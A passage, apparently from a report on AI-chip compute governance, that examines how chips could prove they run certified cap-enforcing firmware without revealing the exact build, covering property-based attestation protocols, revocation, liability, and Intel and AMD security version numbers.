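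Chen and colleagues expected the certifier to publish a list of configurations that are no longer valid. Their protocol also lets the device's owner and the verifier agree on such a list themselves, so a regulator might not have to wait for the certifier. Withdrawal should normally come with a grace period, since withdrawing build C's certificate without one would immediately put 30,000 chips in breach. A vendor may have good reasons to keep a flaw secret until it has a fix, but the certifier should tell the regulator in confidence straight away. Otherwise the regulator could go on accepting a certificate that the certifier knows is wrong.

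### Urgent patches

Suppose the vendor finds a serious security flaw in build C and releases build G to fix it. The Caliptra review took 58 days from the start of testing to the last confirmed fix. If build G took as long to certify, then for about two months the operator would have to choose between a vulnerable build that satisfies the regulator and a safer one that doesn't.

The vendor could give the certifier the patch before releasing it, so that the patch and its certificate come out together. There is often time for this with server firmware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix for a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code beneath most server firmware, could take months to reach deployed machines. AMD likewise directs users to their server manufacturers for updates. But if a manufacturer alters the firmware before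 passing it on, the altered version has a different hash and needs its own certificate. Advance access also helps little if attackers are already using the flaw and the vendor has to release a fix within days.

In that case the certifier could check the changed code, run the link test for a day or two, and issue a provisional certificate that expires after 30 days unless the full examination succeeds. The regulator could instead accept any newer build with the vendor's signature for a fixed period. This is simpler, but the regulator would also accept a mistake like driver 470.05 during that time. A regulator that chose this option could ask for traffic measurements from network switches or other devices outside the chip until the certificate arrived.

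A better solution for future chips is to put the cap in a small component with its own measurement. If the rest of the firmware can't alter or bypass that component, a patch elsewhere leaves the component's hash and certificate unchanged. The certifier would have to establish this separation once for each chip design, after which most urgent patches would need no new certificate for the cap. For existing chips, a provisional certificate after a link test is probably the best compromise.

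### Liability

A false certificate could let an operator train a forbidden model or lead a regulator to accuse the wrong company, and the certifier may not be liable in either case. Chen and colleagues noted in 2006 that such organisations are commonly liable only for intentional misconduct, not for weaknesses they failed to detect. In its Caliptra report, NCC Group likewise accepts no liability for errors or omissions and does not guarantee that its findings will prevent a breach.

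Excusing a certifier from liability is reasonable for a flaw that a competent examiner could have missed. It's less reasonable if the certifier never ran a test listed in the certificate, or ran it on the wrong build. A regulator could make certifiers liable for this kind of negligence, up to a fixed sum covered by insurance, and require them to keep their test records so that a court can tell the two cases apart. Unlimited liability might drive away the few laboratories with the necessary skills, or make them refuse to certify anything complicated.

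The vendor should be liable for errors it caused by giving the certifier false or incomplete information, such as supplying the wrong source code or concealing a debug mode, because it could have prevented them more easily than the laboratory. A government certifier may have legal immunity, and a joint body of rival states would need liability rules in its founding agreement. If the parties use an agreed public list, there is no certifier to sue, so each party bears the losses from its own misjudgements unless it can show that the vendor misled it.

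## Proving that a chip runs certified firmware without saying which

In the invented fleet, the certifier has signed certificates for five configurations, and each chip can report its exact measurements. A translator still has to compare the measurements with the certificates and report to the regulator only whether they match. The translator's location determines whom the regulator has to trust.

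### Where to put the translator

Every option below relies on the chip to measure its firmware honestly and on someone to decide which configurations have the property.

| Location | What else the regulator must trust | Who learns the exact version |
|---|---|---|
| The security chip | Extra code inside the chip | Only the operator |
| Software on the host computer | That software and the operating system beneath it | Only the operator |
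| An outside proxy | The proxy and whoever runs it | The operator and the proxy |
| The boot loader | The boot loader | Only the operator |
| A proof that the regulator checks | The mathematics of the proof | Only the operator |

In Sadeghi and Stüble's simplest design, the security chip checks the property certificate itself. They also suggested giving the chip a group signature key. In a group signature scheme, each member has a different private key, but one public key verifies all the signatures, so a signature doesn't show which member made it. The certifier would publish one public key for the property and create a private key for each certified configuration, which a chip could use only while running that configuration. Some schemes let the certifier add and exclude members, so it could approve a new build or withdraw an old one.

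Translation on the host needs no change to the chip, but the regulator has to trust software on the operator's computer. Sadeghi and Stüble, who distrusted ordinary operating systems, proposed running the translator on a very small security kernel. Even then, the translator would be easier to attack than a chip, for example by eavesdropping on the memory bus.

In *Property Attestation*, Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004) have an outside proxy translate a machine's configuration into properties. The regulator sends the proxy a nonce, the identity of the machine's key and a list of the certifiers it trusts. The proxy requests an ordinary signed report from the machine over a confidential channel, looks up the property certificates for the reported configuration, and sends the regulator a signed list of properties. The operator has to trust the proxy to keep the report secret, and both sides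 have to trust it to translate correctly. The proxy can prove its own integrity with an ordinary report, since there would be only a few approved versions of its software. The translator that could run on top of NVIDIA's attestation service would be a proxy of this kind.

Poritz and colleagues also point out that the list of trusted certifiers can reveal information. If one laboratory had certified only build A and another had certified the rest, a regulator could accept certificates only from the first laboratory. Any chip that passed must then be running build A.

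Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble (2007), in *Realizing property-based attestation and sealing with commonly available hard- and software*, change the start-up process instead. Their boot loader records a value that represents a property, such as the public key of a property certificate, in place of a file's hash. An ordinary attestation report then contains the property. The regulator still has to check the boot loader's own hash, because a modified boot loader could record false properties. An operator might also roll back to an older version. Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues (2009), in *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture*, describe a defence against this rollback that works even if the machine's owner is dishonest.

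With a cryptographic proof, the regulator doesn't have to trust any translator. The operator's software constructs the proof, and the regulator can detect a false one.

### The 2006 protocol

Chen and colleagues published the first full protocol of this kind in 2006. The certifier signs its certificates in advance and can then stay offline. The security chip and the host computer build each proof together.

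The protocol treats the configuration $cs$ and the property $ps$ as numbers. The certifier publishes a key $(n, R_0, R_1, S, Z)$, in which $n$ is the product of two secret primes. To certify that $cs$ has the property $ps$, it picks a random prime $e$ and a random number $v$, and finds a number $A$ for which

$$Z \equiv A^{e}\, R_0^{cs}\, R_1^{ps}\, S^{v} \pmod n$$

Here "mod $n$" means only the remainder after dividing by $n$ counts. The certificate is $(A, e, v)$. Anyone can check it, but finding $A$ requires taking an $e$-th root modulo $n$, which is believed to be infeasible on ordinary computers without the secret primes. The equation contains both $cs$ and $ps$, so an operator can't reuse the certificate for different firmware or a different property.

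When the regulator sends a nonce, the chip picks a random number $r$ and computes a Pedersen commitment to its configuration:

$$C = g^{cs}\, h^{r} \bmod P$$

The numbers $g$, $h$ and the large prime $P$ are public. The chip signs $C$ together with the nonce and gives the host the signature, $C$ and $r$. The signature shows that $C$ contains the configuration the chip measured.

For example, let $P = 23$, $g = 3$ and $h = 2$, and suppose a chip running build D has $cs = 4$ and picks $r = 7$. When divided by 23, $3^4$ leaves remainder 12, $2^7$ leaves remainder 13, and $12 \times 13 = 156$ leaves remainder 18, so $C = 18$. The powers of 3 repeat after 11 values modulo 23, so exponents count modulo $Q = 11$. Each of the 11 possible configurations has exactly one value of $r$ that gives 18. For instance, $cs = 6$ and $r = 2$ also give 18. Someone who sees only the 18 therefore learns nothing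 about the configuration, however much computing power they have.

The host now has to show that the certificate and the commitment contain the same configuration. It first disguises the certificate by picking a random $w$ and computing $\hat A = A S^{w}$ and $\hat v = v - we$. The disguised certificate still satisfies the certifier's equation, because the extra powers of $S$ cancel. The host then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the regulator that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the host knows values of $cs$, $e$, $\hat v$ and $r$ that satisfy both

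$$\frac{Z}{R_1^{ps}} \equiv \pm \hat A^{e}\, R_0^{cs}\, S^{\hat v} \pmod n \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = g^{cs}\, h^{r} \bmod P$$

To construct the proof, the host picks a random number to stand in for each secret and puts these numbers into both equations. It hashes the results with the nonce to get a challenge $c$. For each secret, it then sends the random number plus $c$ times the secret. For the configuration, this response is

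$$s_{cs} = t + c \cdot cs$$

where $t$ is the random number that conceals $cs$. The regulator puts the responses into both equations and checks that it gets the same hash. It uses the same $s_{cs}$ in each equation, so the proof fails if the certificate is for one configuration and the chip committed to another.

With the key lengths that Chen and colleagues chose, the proof takes about one kilobyte, plus the chip's signature. Its length doesn't depend on how many configurations the certifier has approved.

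### Checking that the hidden configuration is still valid

The regulator never sees the certificate, so it can't check the certificate against a list of withdrawn ones. Chen and colleagues let the host prove that its hidden configuration is not on a list of revoked configurations.

For each revoked configuration $cs_j$, both sides compute $G_j = C / g^{cs_j}$. The host picks a random number $\beta$ and sends

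$$D_j = h^{r\beta}\, G_j^{-\beta} = g^{-\beta(cs - cs_j)} \bmod P$$

If the chip runs the revoked configuration, the exponent is zero and $D_j = 1$, so the regulator rejects the chip. Otherwise, $\beta$ makes $D_j$ look like a random number. The host also sends $F = f^{r}$, where $f$ is another public number, and proves that it computed all these values correctly.

In the small example, let builds A to D have the numbers 1 to 4, and let build E with its setting locked have the number 5. If the certifier has revoked build A and the host picks $\beta = 2$, the result is $D = 13$ and the chip passes. If the certifier had revoked build D instead, the result would be 1.

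The check takes longer as the revoked list grows, since the host needs one $D_j$ for each entry. Chen and colleagues also allow the two sides to negotiate the list, which a regulator could misuse by asking a chip to prove that it isn't running build A, then build B, and so on until only one possible build remained. An operator should therefore accept only a list that the certifier has published for everyone.

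### What the security theorem covers

According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, the protocol is secure under the discrete logarithm and strong RSA assumptions, in the random oracle model. Secure here means that nobody can produce a valid proof without a genuine chip in a certified configuration, and that the verifier can't work out which configuration the chip is in.

The discrete logarithm assumption is that nobody can feasibly find $x$ from $g^{x} \bmod P$. The strong RSA assumption is that, given $n$ and $Z$, nobody can feasibly find any $A$ and any $e$ greater than 1 with $A^{e} \equiv Z \pmod n$. In the random oracle model, the proof treats the hash function as if its outputs were truly random. No real hash function has truly random outputs, so the theorem is strong evidence that the protocol is secure but not quite a guarantee.

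The theorem assumes that the chip and the certifier work correctly. If the certifier mistakenly approved build F, which has no cap, a chip running it would still produce a valid proof.

### The 2008 protocol, without certificates

*Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) eliminated the certificate. The two sides agree on a list of acceptable configurations $cs_1, \dots, cs_n$, and the host proves that the chip's configuration is on the list.

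The chip commits to its configuration and signs the commitment as before. Both sides then derive one key for each configuration on the list:

$$y_j = C / g^{cs_j} = g^{cs - cs_j}\, h^{r} \bmod P$$

For the chip's actual configuration, the powers of $g$ cancel and leave $y_j = h^{r}$. This is an ordinary public key whose private key is $r$, and the host knows $r$. It doesn't know the private keys for the others. In the small example, the keys are:

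| Configuration | Number | Derived key |
|---|---|---|
| Build A | 1 | 6 |
| Build B | 2 | 2 |
| Build C | 3 | 16 |
| Build D | 4 | 13 |
| Build E, setting locked | 5 | 12 |

The matching key is 13, because $2^{7}$ leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23.

The host now makes a ring signature, which shows that the signer knows the private key for one of several public keys without revealing which one. Unlike a group signature, it needs no manager to issue keys, and nobody has a key that can identify the signer later.

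The host starts by picking a random number for every key except its own, say $c_1 = 3$, $c_2 = 1$, $c_3 = 2$ and $c_5 = 6$, and one more random number, $\alpha = 5$. It computes

$$z = 2^{5} \cdot 6^{3} \cdot 2^{1} \cdot 16^{2} \cdot 12^{6} \bmod 23 = 4$$

and hashes $z$ with the keys and the nonce. Suppose the hash is 10. The five numbers $c_1$ to $c_5$ must add up to 10 modulo 11, so the host has no choice about the last one: $c_4 = 10 - 12 = -2$, which is 9 modulo 11. Finally, it uses its private key to compute

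$$s = \alpha - c_4\, r = 5 - 9 \times 7 = -58 \equiv 8 \pmod{11}$$

The signature is 8, followed by 3, 1, 2, 9 and 6. The regulator computes

$$2^{8} \cdot 6^{3} \cdot 2^{1} \cdot 16^{2} \cdot 13^{9} \cdot 12^{6} \bmod 23 = 4$$

hashes this in the same way to get 10, and confirms that $3 + 1 + 2 + 9 + 6 = 21$ is also 10 modulo 11. The host picked four of the numbers freely and had to accept the fifth, but nothing in the signature shows which was which. Without a private key, it could not have found a value of $s$ to go with the number it was forced to accept.

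A ring signature for $n$ configurations contains $n + 1$ numbers. At the 160 bits per number that Chen and colleagues used in 2008, a signature for the fleet's five certified configurations contains six numbers, or 120 bytes. Each further configuration adds 20 bytes, so a list of 1,000 would need about 20 kilobytes. With 256-bit numbers, a signature for five configurations takes up 192 bytes, and each further configuration adds 32. The chip's work doesn't grow with the list, because it makes only one commitment and one signature.

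For a short list, the 2008 protocol seems to suit a regulator better than the 2006 one. It is simpler, and the parties can withdraw a configuration by deleting it from the list, without a separate revocation proof. But as Imamura observes, although the protocol itself needs no trusted party, one is still needed to inspect each listed configuration.

### Why the numbers must be large

The small example is insecure because anyone can list the 11 powers of 3 and find that $3^{7}$ leaves remainder 2, which means $\log_g h = 7$. A host that knows this can cheat.

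Suppose a chip runs build F, which is number 6 and isn't on the list, and picks $r = 2$. Its commitment is $3^{6} \cdot 2^{2} \bmod 23 = 18$, the same as before. The number 2 isn't the private key for any of the five derived keys. But a host that knows $\log_g h$ can work out that $3^{4} \cdot 2^{7}$ also gives 18. It can then use 7 as its private key and pass the chip off as running build D. The chip's signature on the commitment is genuine, so the regulator can't detect the fraud.

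The security proof uses the same relationship in reverse. If a host knew a second private key $r'$ that matched a listed configuration $cs_j$, it could compute

$$\log_g h = \frac{cs - cs_j}{r' - r} \bmod Q = \frac{6 - 4}{7 - 2} \bmod 11 = 7$$

A host can therefore cheat in this way only if it can find a discrete logarithm. Chen and colleagues suggested a 1,024-bit $P$ and a 160-bit $Q$ in 2008. Nobody could list all the powers with numbers that large, but a 1,024-bit $P$ is too short by current standards. The operator also mustn't choose $g$ and $h$ itself, because it could pick $g$, set $h = g^{7}$, and so know the logarithm. One solution is to derive $h$ by hashing a public phrase.

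Chen and colleagues show that the probability of a successful forgery after $q$ runs of the protocol is at most

$$\frac{q^{2}}{2^{160}} + \varepsilon_{\text{chip}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ring}} + \varepsilon_{\log}$$

The last three terms are the probabilities of forging the chip's signature, forging a ring signature and finding the discrete logarithm. The first term allows for a repeated nonce and would be only about $10^{-31}$ even if all 100,000 chips reported every day for ten years.

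The commitment and the ring signature both hide the configuration even from someone with unlimited computing power, so secrecy doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. However, the list of certified builds can still reveal the configuration. A regulator that knew how common each build was could guess build C and be right 30% of the time. If it ran the protocol once with builds A, B and C on the list and again with C, D and E, any chip that passed both times would have to be running build C. Chen and colleagues therefore advise the operator to refuse lists that are too short and to guard against repeated queries with different lists. Even if the certifier removes build A from the list for a legitimate reason, the chips that passed before the removal and fail after it were probably running that build.

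### What this would take on an AI chip

On an AI chip, the built-in processor that signs attestation reports would sign the commitment too. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines, describes a similar arrangement in server processors, where a key rooted in the silicon signs both the measurement and some data that the virtual machine supplies. An operator couldn't just put a commitment in that data, because the report would still contain the measurement, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the commitment matched it.

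The chip therefore needs a new command that computes a commitment from its own stored measurements and signs the commitment instead of the measurements. Chen and colleagues noted in 2008 that the security chips of the time already supported the necessary operations and would need only a firmware change. The same is probably true of AI chips, which already generate signatures. But because of secure boot, only the vendor could make the change.

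The vendor would also have to choose which measurements go into the committed configuration. If the commitment covered all of them, a GPU whose fuses had changed during a memory repair could have a configuration that wasn't on any list. The commitment should cover only the measurements that affect the property, including the locked setting for build E. The certificate for the chip's signing key can also reveal which firmware the chip runs, because in some designs it contains a hash of the firmware.

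The operator's server would be the host. The operator has to trust the server to keep $r$ secret, because anyone who knows $r$ can test each listed configuration against $C$ and find the right one. The regulator doesn't have to trust the server, because a compromised server could reveal the firmware version but couldn't make a chip with build F appear to have a cap.

Chen and colleagues also considered a much simpler design in 2008. The verifier sends the chip the list and a nonce, and the chip compares its configuration with each entry. It then signs the list, the nonce and a bit indicating whether it found a match. They rejected this design because security chips had very little memory and longer lists would slow them down. An AI chip would have enough memory to hold five 48-byte hashes and could check them quickly.

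Both designs need new firmware from the vendor, so this simpler one is probably better for most AI chips. It has less cryptography to get wrong, and the regulator can exclude a withdrawn build by sending a shorter list. The chip should accept only lists signed by the certifier. Otherwise, a regulator could send a list with a single entry and learn the exact version. A commitment is still useful if the list is very long, or if the operator may need to open the commitment later in a dispute.

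### Later schemes

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient property-based authentication scheme in the standard model*, wanted a security proof that doesn't treat the hash function as random. They used pairings, functions that combine two hidden values so that a verifier can check how their exponents are related. They compared their scheme with a pairing-based one from 2010:

| | 2010 scheme | 2019 scheme |
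|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 2 hashes and 5 group elements | 2 hashes and 3 group elements |
| Attestation, excluding the chip's signature | 6 group elements, 1 hash and 5 other numbers | 6 group elements |
| Chip's exponentiations | 1 single and 1 double | 1 double |
| Pairings to verify, as listed | 4 | None |

The 2019 scheme saves less than the comparison suggests. Its two verification equations contain six pairings, although the comparison lists none. The scheme also uses a group whose size is a product of two secret primes, so each element is at least as long as that product. If the product were 2,048 bits, as in the 2006 protocol, the six elements would take at least 1,536 bytes, more than the whole 2006 proof.

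The 2019 scheme has a more serious weakness in its certificates. The certificate that a configuration $cs$ has property $ps$ contains the value $g^{ps/(\gamma + cs)}$, where $\gamma$ is the certifier's secret. An operator can raise this value to the power $ps'/ps$ and get a valid certificate for any other property $ps'$. If the certifier had confirmed only that build F supports secure boot, the operator could turn that certificate into one for the bandwidth cap.

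An online check by the certifier should catch this, because the verifier sends it each commitment and the certifier looks up the combination of configuration and property. But the certifier does this by using a secret key to work out which configuration the commitment contains, so Yue and colleagues give up two advantages of the 2006 protocol, in which the certifier could stay offline and never learned what a particular chip was running.

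Other recent work uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to produce the certificates. Imamura's scheme runs two programs inside TEEs. The first audits the vendor's secret source code and signs the verdict together with a hash of the code. The second compiles the code and signs the same hash together with the measurement of the compiled program. A verifier can match the two hashes to link a running program to the audit without seeing its code. Unlike an ordinary property certificate, this is evidence that the audit took place.

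Imamura's scheme protects the contents of the firmware, but the verifier still receives its measurement and could tell which chips run the same build. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using attested audits to draw up the list and a ring signature to prove membership. The regulator would have to specify which audits it wanted, because a vendor could otherwise run many and show only the favourable ones. Imamura's prototype only generates audit certificates, using a syntax check and a security scanner for Python, so it would need considerably more work to handle chip firmware.

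The scheme also depends on the TEE's signing key staying secret. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracted such keys from current processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the audits. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) uses TEEs to certify software, datasets, models, and temporary facts about a computation, such as where it ran.

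For chips already on sale, a general zero-knowledge proof may be the best option because the vendor wouldn't have to change the chip. The host would keep the chip's ordinary signed report secret and prove that the report has a valid signature, the right nonce and a measurement on the certified list. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out in 2004 that such proofs were possible in principle, and developers have since built tools for related tasks.

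*Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* describes open-source software that checks reports from Intel's SGX, a type of TEE, inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The virtual machine runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly, which a blockchain can then check. TikTok has a prototype in which an attestation verifier proves to relying parties that it checked a report properly. The prototype needs an initial set-up, which a consortium could carry out. Both projects were designed to prove that a report was checked correctly, but a similar proof could hide the measurement by treating it as a private input.

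Imamura considers general zero-knowledge proofs impractical for heavy tasks such as compiling or auditing software, because the computation they require grows with the complexity of the statement. Checking a few signatures and a short list is a much smaller task. A regulator that wanted to hide firmware versions on existing chips could reasonably start by testing this method.

### Quantum computers

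A large quantum computer could factor $n$ and find discrete logarithms, so it would break the 2006, 2008 and 2019 schemes. An operator with one could forge proofs as easily as in the small example.

Proofs that a regulator had already collected would mostly stay private even from someone with a quantum computer, because a Pedersen commitment hides its contents unconditionally. The revocation check from 2006 is an exception because it publishes $F = f^{r}$, from which a quantum computer could recover $r$ and then the configuration. The 2019 scheme is another, since anyone who factored the size of its group could read the commitments, as the certifier can.

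None of the three papers offers a quantum-resistant version. Cryptographers have built commitments and ring signatures from problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and no efficient quantum attack on those problems is known. Some of these commitments also let a verifier subtract each listed configuration, as the 2008 protocol requires, but the resulting proofs are usually much longer. Zero-knowledge proofs that rely only on hash functions are another possibility, although the chip's own signature would also have to resist quantum attack.

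The simpler design, in which the chip compares its configuration with the list, would be much easier to make quantum-resistant. It needs only a hash function and an ordinary digital signature, and NIST has already standardised quantum-resistant signatures.

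## Security version numbers as a coarse property

Vendors already certify that a firmware build has every important security fix up to some point, a property that many builds can share. They record this as a security version number (SVN), which a chip could report without naming its exact build. A regulator might be tempted to use SVNs for a bandwidth cap too, because the infrastructure already exists.

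### How an SVN differs from a version number

An ordinary version number changes with every release, but the SVN rises only with important security fixes, so several releases can have the same one. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice on Intel's customer forum, Scott_R_Intel describes the SVN as a value for the "security worthiness" of a component and says Intel may raise it when fixing a flaw in microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. Some fixes may therefore not change the SVN.

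The SVN also prevents rollback. The vendor's signature on an old build stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it, so secure boot alone would let an operator reinstall it. To stop this, the vendor puts the SVN inside the signed firmware, where the operator can't alter it, and the chip stores a minimum in its fuses. In a simple design, each burnt fuse raises the minimum by one. A chip with $m$ burnt fuses then starts firmware only if

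$$\mathrm{SVN} \ge m$$

Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so the minimum SVN can only rise. A cautious vendor would wait before burning a fuse, in case the new firmware is faulty and customers need the old version back. Until the vendor burns it, a chip running firmware with an SVN of 4 can still return to a build with an SVN of 3.

Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the fuses. Kisliakov and colleagues warned in their review of Caliptra that attackers often disturb a chip as it reads a fuse, which can flip a bit in the result. Caliptra's defences did not cover such reads. The reviewers suggested reading each value several times, with random delays between reads.

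### TCB recovery, from flaw to enforcement

Intel uses a process called TCB recovery to tell verifiers that older firmware is unsafe, because raising an SVN doesn't do so. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a report to be believed. Recovery 21, a recent case, covers only TDX, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a review of TDX that Google and Intel carried out in 2025. The review found five vulnerabilities, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Intel fixed them in the TDX module, the software that manages the isolated machines. Recovery 21 began the same month the report came out and probably covers at least some of the vulnerabilities.

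Operators then install the fixed firmware, which has a higher SVN. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists version 1.5.24 of the TDX module as the fix for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors. Some operators can load it while the server is running, but others have to restart. Recovery 20 took more work because many servers needed new start-up firmware from their manufacturers.

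Intel certifies a processor's attestation key separately for each TCB level, which is a set of SVNs for all the relevant components. After patching, the operator fetches the certificate for the new level.

Intel also publishes a signed list of TCB levels. Fortanix, a security company, describes this list as a summary of which security updates exist and which versions count as insecure. The verifier compares the server with it. Intel uses 17 SVNs for this, 16 for components such as microcode and start-up firmware and one for its own certification software. Starting at the top of the list, the verifier looks for the first level whose required SVNs $t_i$ are all met by the server's SVNs $s_i$:

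$$s_i \ge t_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } 17$$

In a sample list from Intel's documentation, two levels require the same 16 component SVNs. The first also requires an SVN of at least 11 for the certification software and has the status "UpToDate", while the second requires only 5 and has the status "OutOfDate". A server that meets the component requirements but has an SVN of 8 for the certification software would match only the second level. If even one component SVN were below the required value, the server would match neither level, however high its other SVNs were. For TDX, the verifier also compares SVNs from the virtual machine's report.

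### A grace period of a year

Verifiers don't have to enforce the new levels at once. Intel explains that an immediate change to "out of date" could cut off a large share of a service's users, who haven't had time to patch. Intel therefore offers each list on request on the day of disclosure and makes it the default 12 months later.

| Recovery | Disclosed, new levels available on request | New levels become the default |
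|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A verifier that used the default in December 2026 would get the levels from August 2025. It could report a server as up to date even if the operator had ignored every TDX fix from February. A regulator that wanted up-to-date servers would have to specify which recovery it meant, and Intel's service lets a verifier request one by number.

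The regulator should also get the list directly from Intel. An older Intel procedure lets an operator create its own grace period by downloading the old list the day before the new one appears, patching its servers, fetching new certificates, and only then downloading the new list. This is sensible for a company checking its own servers, but a regulated operator could use it to delay a failing result.

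Slow enforcement has harmed real services. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examines Secret Network and PowerDVD, two products that relied on SGX, Intel's older isolation technology. Neither met its original security goals, which the paper attributes to long update timelines and a complicated manual process.

There can also be a gap before a recovery begins. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released microcode for a flaw in some Xeon 6 processors while the TCB recovery was only planned. On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed more serious flaws in the TDX module, affecting versions 1.5.28 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons. A server with module version 1.5.24 would satisfy recovery 21 and still have those flaws.

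### AMD's versioned chip keys

Each AMD server processor derives its signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, from its firmware's SVNs and a secret unique to the chip. A new SVN therefore produces a new key, and AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and SVNs.

The derivation has to stop old firmware from obtaining a newer key. A chain of hashes can do this. If $k_v$ is the secret for SVN $v$, then

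$$k_{v-1} = h(k_v)$$

Firmware with an SVN of 4 receives $k_4$ and can compute $k_3$ by hashing it, but it can't reverse the hash to get $k_5$. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the old firmware and stole $k_3$ could forge reports for SVN 3 and below. The attacker could not pretend that the chip had been patched, so a verifier that required an SVN of 4 would reject the forgeries. This protection fails if someone extracts the chip's original secret, because every key comes from it.

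A certificate made inside a TEE may also need replacing after a recovery. Imamura points out that once the vendor revokes the TEE's old TCB level, audit and build certificates issued under it no longer pass verification, and someone has to rerun the computation that produced them. If the rebuilt firmware had a different hash, the operator would have to install it on every chip. A build process that always produces identical output avoids that reinstallation.

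### Statuses and advisories

Intel's result depends on settings as well as SVNs, so a fully patched server can still fall short of "UpToDate".

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The server meets the newest level on the chosen list |
| OutOfDate | The server meets only an older level |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a setting may leave the server exposed |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Programs on the server need their own protection against a flaw |
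| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is old and a setting also needs attention |

One of the settings controls the processor's voltage. If that setting is unlocked, the server gets the status "ConfigurationNeeded". This status is close to what a regulator would need for build E in the invented fleet, whose cap depends on a locked setting. "SWHardeningNeeded" is less informative because Intel's service can't detect whether a program has the protection, so programs with and without it can get the same status.

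The result can also include advisory identifiers, which point to the flaws behind a poor status. These help the operator but also reveal a good deal about the firmware. The sample token from Kostal and colleagues lists INTEL-SA-01192 and INTEL-SA-01245. Intel fixed both in version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, so anyone reading the token could infer that the server runs an older version. The list isn't always complete. Until a release in late 2025 fixed it, a fault in Intel's verification software could omit advisories about the TDX module, although the status itself was correct.

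Intel has made mistakes in the levels too. According to Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, the first version of that list required new start-up firmware on some servers when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. If a regulator had relied on the list, operators who had patched correctly would have appeared to be in breach.

A status can also reflect Intel's support policy. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for flaws and gives it no positive result after the next recovery. Before that point, there may be a period when Intel offers further updates for a fee. If a vendor of AI chips had a similar policy, it could make old chips fail a regulator's check by ending support for them, even if their caps still worked.

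### Which AI chips report an SVN

The common attestation formats can all include an SVN. In DICE, a scheme in which each layer of a device's firmware gets its own certificate, the certificate can list the firmware's SVN beside its version and hash. CoRIM, a format for reference files that the IETF is drafting, lets a vendor specify either an exact SVN or a minimum, such as "at least 4". SPDM, the protocol for requesting measurements, has a measurement type for SVNs, but a device doesn't have to supply one. Caliptra compares the SVN of its own firmware with a minimum held in fuses and includes the SVN in its DICE certificates.

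Intel's published sample of NVIDIA's token for Blackwell GPUs has no SVN. The format from Kostal and colleagues includes every SVN for the Intel processor, but for the GPU it includes only a true-or-false claim about whether the DICE information in the GPU's certificates matches the reference files. A translator for NVIDIA GPUs would therefore need a table from NVIDIA listing the SVN of each release. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card does report SVNs. AMD supports SPDM, but that doesn't establish whether the Instinct MI455X reports an SVN.

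### A minimum SVN on the invented fleet

An SVN of at least 4 is already a property in Sadeghi and Stüble's sense, and the vendor certifies it by signing firmware that contains the number. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* treats such a requirement as normal and says that a remote party can check that a server is up to date or at an expected level.

The property also partly hides which build a chip is running. In the hypothetical fleet, a chip that passes could be running any of four builds. A device with many separate SVNs reveals more. Intel's full set of 17 numbers could narrow a server's firmware down to one or two releases, so an operator that wanted secrecy would forward only whether the numbers meet the required minimums.

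The trouble is that the answer has little to do with the cap:

| Configuration | SVN | Passes "at least 4" | Enforces the cap | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | 3 | No | Yes | 10,000 |
| Build B | 3 | No | Yes | 20,000 |
| Build C | 4 | Yes | Yes | 30,000 |
| Build D | 4 | Yes | Yes | 25,000 |
| Build E, setting locked | 4 | Yes | Yes | 15,000 |
| Build E, setting unlocked | 4 | Yes | No | None |
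| Build F | 4 | Yes | No | None |

As with AR4SI's security scores, this rule would reject 30,000 compliant chips and accept build F. A different minimum wouldn't help, because a minimum of 3 would accept every configuration, including build F, and a minimum of 5 would reject the whole fleet.

Rollback protection has the same limitation. With a fuse minimum of 4, a chip can't return to builds A or B, but it can switch from build C to build F and back between reports, because both have an SVN of 4. The fuses would then block the operator from installing two builds that have the cap but allow one that doesn't.

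The SVN works as designed. The vendor raises it to mark fixes that protect the chip's owner, and an owner who wants faster links loses nothing when the cap disappears. An "at least" rule also assumes that each level keeps everything earlier levels had. That is reasonable for security fixes, which vendors rarely remove, but a later release could drop a cap, as happened with the RTX 3060's mining limit.

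A minimum SVN is still useful alongside a property certificate, because a flaw in old firmware might let the operator bypass the cap or forge a report. The certifier could consider such flaws when deciding which builds to list.

### A separate counter for governance

A vendor could add a second number, perhaps called a governance version number, that has the same rollback protection but shows whether a build enforces the cap. The certifier would allow a value of 1 only for builds that always enforce it. Builds A to D would get 1 and build F would get 0. Build E would also get 0 unless the vendor changed the build to lock the setting every time, or the chip reported the lock separately.

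If the fuses held a governance minimum of 1, build F would not start. A property certificate can't prevent forbidden firmware from starting, and only helps the regulator recognise it after the operator has installed it. The counter would also reveal less than the SVN about which build is running, because builds A to D would all report the same value.

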